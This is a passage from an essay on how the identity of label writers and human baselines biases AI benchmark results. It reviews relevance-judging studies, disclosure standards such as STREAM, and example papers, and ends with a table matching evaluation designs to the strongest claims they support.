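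Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, compared three kinds of judges. Gold judges had invented the topics and were experts in the task, silver judges were experts who hadn't invented the topics, and bronze judges were neither. The groups disagreed about individual documents. Replacing gold labels with silver ones hardly affected the ranking of systems, but replacing them with bronze ones changed it noticeably. Bailey and colleagues describe the differences as small but consistent, and conclude that bronze judges may not be able to replace the experts.

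The gold and silver judges may have shared more than expertise. The topics came from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and *Overview of the TREC 2008 Enterprise Track* refers to the CSIRO judges as "insiders". When outside participants took over the judging in 2008, the organisers gave them the agency's final replies to the enquiries on which the topics were based, because earlier data suggested they needed extra material to judge comparably. That makes outsiders' labels more like those of insiders, which is useful if the insiders are right about what a good answer is, but it would defeat the purpose of a test for authorship bias.

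Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues (2016) found a similar result for medical searches in *Assessors Agreement*, which compared labels from paid medical students with labels from unpaid medical students and from laypeople. Replacing the paid students' labels with those from either of the other groups changed the ranking considerably. The unpaid students had no training and little time, and they tended to judge whether a page matched the words of the search, whereas the paid students judged whether it fitted the patient's case. Two rubric writers might likewise apply different standards.

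Palotti and colleagues also report correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 when one paid student's labels replaced another's. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 13 of the 66 queries had labels from two paid students, so the labels for the other 53 stayed the same.

Most of these experiments predate language models. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated Voorhees's experiment on a 2019 benchmark that researchers still use heavily. Eight academics relabelled its 43 topics, two per topic. Agreement with the original labels was even lower than in the older studies, but the overall ranking of systems was again stable. But systems built on large language models, or trained to imitate them, moved the most and often dropped.

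| Study | Labels compared | τ between rankings | Pairs of systems that swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voorhees | Topic author and other assessors | 0.89 to 0.95 | 2.5% to 5.5% |
| Bailey and colleagues | Gold and silver | 0.94 to 0.96 | 2% to 3% |
| Bailey and colleagues | Gold and bronze | 0.66 to 0.73 | 13.5% to 17% |
| Palotti and colleagues | Paid and unpaid medical students | 0.64 to 0.81 | 9.5% to 18% |
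| Palotti and colleagues | Paid medical students and laypeople | 0.67 to 0.75 | 12.5% to 16.5% |
| Palotti and colleagues | Paid medical students and random labels | 0.32 to 0.60 | 20% to 34% |
| Parry and colleagues | Original and new judges | 0.88 to 0.90 | 5% to 6% |

A τ that sounds respectable can mean that the labels contribute almost nothing. On one measure of search quality, the random labels still gave a τ of 0.60, and the unpaid students' labels gave only 0.64.

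### Does the reassurance extend to comparisons with people?

Judging by these experiments, if the people who relabel a benchmark have real expertise, the ranking of the models will probably stay the same, at least when the models differ by more than a little.

This reassurance doesn't extend to comparisons between models and people. Most of the search systems had no connection with any particular judge, so changing the judge affected them all in much the same way. But the views of a person in a human baseline may be close to the label writer's or far from them. Parry and colleagues show the effect by scoring their new judges as if they were search systems. Against the original labels, the averaged judgements of the two new judges scored 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards putting the most relevant results near the top. The best language-model systems scored between 0.78 and 0.80, about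 the same as the people. Had the new judges' averaged judgements been the golden labels, the same people would have scored a perfect 1 and clearly beaten the systems, even though the order of the systems would have stayed much the same.

The retrieval benchmarks also had many topics with different authors, so differences in strictness partly cancel out. That can't happen in LMCA because one person labelled nearly everything.

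A system can also learn a particular judge's preferences. NIST's *What is going on here?*, a conference presentation, attributes to Voorhees the claim that retrieval systems can reach at most 65% precision at 65% recall, because people agree with one another only that well. (Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the system retrieves.) But Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, point to reports of considerably better results from systems that use relevance feedback, learning from a reviewer's decisions as the search goes on. One plausible explanation is that these systems learn what this reviewer counts as relevant, which a second expert has no chance to do. Similarly, a model that matches an author's labels better than outside experts do may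 have learned the author's preferences without being better at the task.

NIST slides on this tradition of testing state that absolute scores change with the assessor and that people can't reach the theoretical maximum. Only comparisons between systems on the same test collection are meaningful. A claim that a model has reached "expert level" treats the experts' score as fixed, but that score is the part of the result that depends most on who wrote the labels. Builders with a small budget for outside experts should therefore use it to check the gap between models and people before they check the ranking of the models.

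### What to disclose

Readers can apply few of these tests themselves, so they depend on what the builders report. The most detailed reporting requirements are in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It lists 28 things that a company's report on a model should state, each scored as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied.

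| Subject | What STREAM asks for |
|---|---|
| Answer key or rubric | The writers' qualifications and affiliation, the model developer's role if it shared the work, any independent checks, and what happened to ambiguous questions |
| Human graders | Their qualifications, affiliation, number and recruitment, whether grading was blinded, how they settled disagreements, and a measure of agreement |
| Human baseline | Who took part and how they were recruited, their scores, how their test differed from the model's, and how the builders got them to perform at their best |

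A report with no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. If it uses an unmodified public benchmark, it can meet the minimum reporting requirement for the answer key by naming the benchmark and its designers' affiliation. Readers may therefore still have to look elsewhere to find out who wrote the labels.

STREAM assesses only how an evaluation is reported, so a company whose employees wrote the questions, rubric and reference answers could get full marks by saying so clearly. One of its model examples describes a rubric that a research team refined while reading graded answers. Two more experts then checked the questions, and the team removed five on which the experts disagreed. The description is clear, but revising a rubric after seeing answers makes authorship bias more likely, and removing disputed questions hides disagreement between experts. The checklist also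 has no question about whether the people in the baseline helped write the rubric, which is the most important fact for assessing this bias.

Companies don't yet meet the STREAM standard consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' spring 2025 reports with it. All three companies gave some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from every report.

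Most benchmarks fall short of the guidance on human baselines. McCaslin and colleagues, citing work by Wei and colleagues, criticize reports that place a model "above human average" without stating how expert the humans were. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for documenting evaluations, adds that builders should pilot the test and calibrate the baseline before the evaluation begins, and explain why their ground truth is valid. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked reports on 101 benchmarks for models that handle images. Human baselines appeared in 49, but only one report stated a time limit and only one gave the screen resolution. Such details can change a baseline, since an expert with ten minutes for a memo will do worse than one with a day.

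*Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review of benchmark validity, found similar gaps in 445 papers. Authors had handcrafted at least some of the test items in 43.3% of the benchmarks, which made this the most common source of items. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. The review's coding was imperfect, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.52 on the 46 papers that reviewers coded twice, but errors of that size wouldn't turn 16% into a majority. Its checklist recommends that builders describe their raters and use scores that reflect real variation in subjective labels, instead of reducing them to a single correct answer. Like STREAM, it doesn't cover whether any of the label writers were also in the human baseline.

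A few papers disclose their authors' role in the labels. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that helps experts check machine-written explanations of what individual features inside a language model respond to. To measure how well three experts did with it, one author and Claude Opus 4.8 each labelled 233 features. The author then read the model's reasons and decided the final labels. The paper says this reference set reflects "the author's interpretation of the diagnostic categories rather than independent ground truth".

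The three experts' combined labels had an average F1 score of 0.62 across the categories, which Kim and colleagues treat as a measure of label quality. Given the disclosure, it measures how closely the experts agreed with one author who had read a model's reasoning. That author didn't see the experts' labels, which prevented direct copying, and spent longer on each feature than the experts could. But the experts disagreed mainly about how strict to be, and an author with a different threshold would have ranked them differently. Kim and colleagues could have tested this by having outside experts relabel a sample of the 233 features.

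In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) discloses how a set of code-quality scores was produced. Engineers scored 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model adjusted to match their scores labelled the other 39. Wahi declines to call the combined set "expert human labels" and notes that most of the later figures therefore measure agreement with a model.

A good disclosure puts these facts next to the headline result. For the flood benchmark, it might read: "One member of our team wrote the rubric and another wrote all the reference memos. Six outside engineers, who had seen neither, supplied the baseline. The model led them by 6 points. When five outside planners rewrote the reference memos for 60 of the tasks, its lead on those tasks fell from 6 points to 1." Readers can then judge the lead without searching an appendix to find out who wrote what.

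### The strongest claim each arrangement supports

A weak design can't support a strong claim, even if the paper discloses the weakness. The 2025 comparison of GPT-5 with Cooper's co-authors shows who came closer to Cooper's judgement, and TASTE shows how well models match researchers who apply Anthropic's standards. In the table below, the "outside experts" who provide the labels are always different people from those who provide the baseline.

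| Rubric | Labels | Human baseline | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Authors | None | Model A matches the authors' judgement more closely than model B does |
| Authors | Authors | Insiders | The model matches the authors' judgement more or less closely than their colleagues do |
| Authors | Authors | Outside experts | The model predicts the authors' judgement better or worse than outside experts do |
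| Authors | Outside experts | Outside experts | By the authors' standards, the model agrees with experts more or less than another expert does |
| Outside experts | Outside experts from one school of thought | Outside experts from the same school | The model does better or worse than experts, as that school judges the work |
| Outside experts | Outside experts from several schools | Outside experts from several schools | The model does better or worse than experts in the field, as the field judges the work |
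| Anyone | Proofs, calculations or real outcomes | Outside experts | The model is more or less accurate than experts on questions of this kind |
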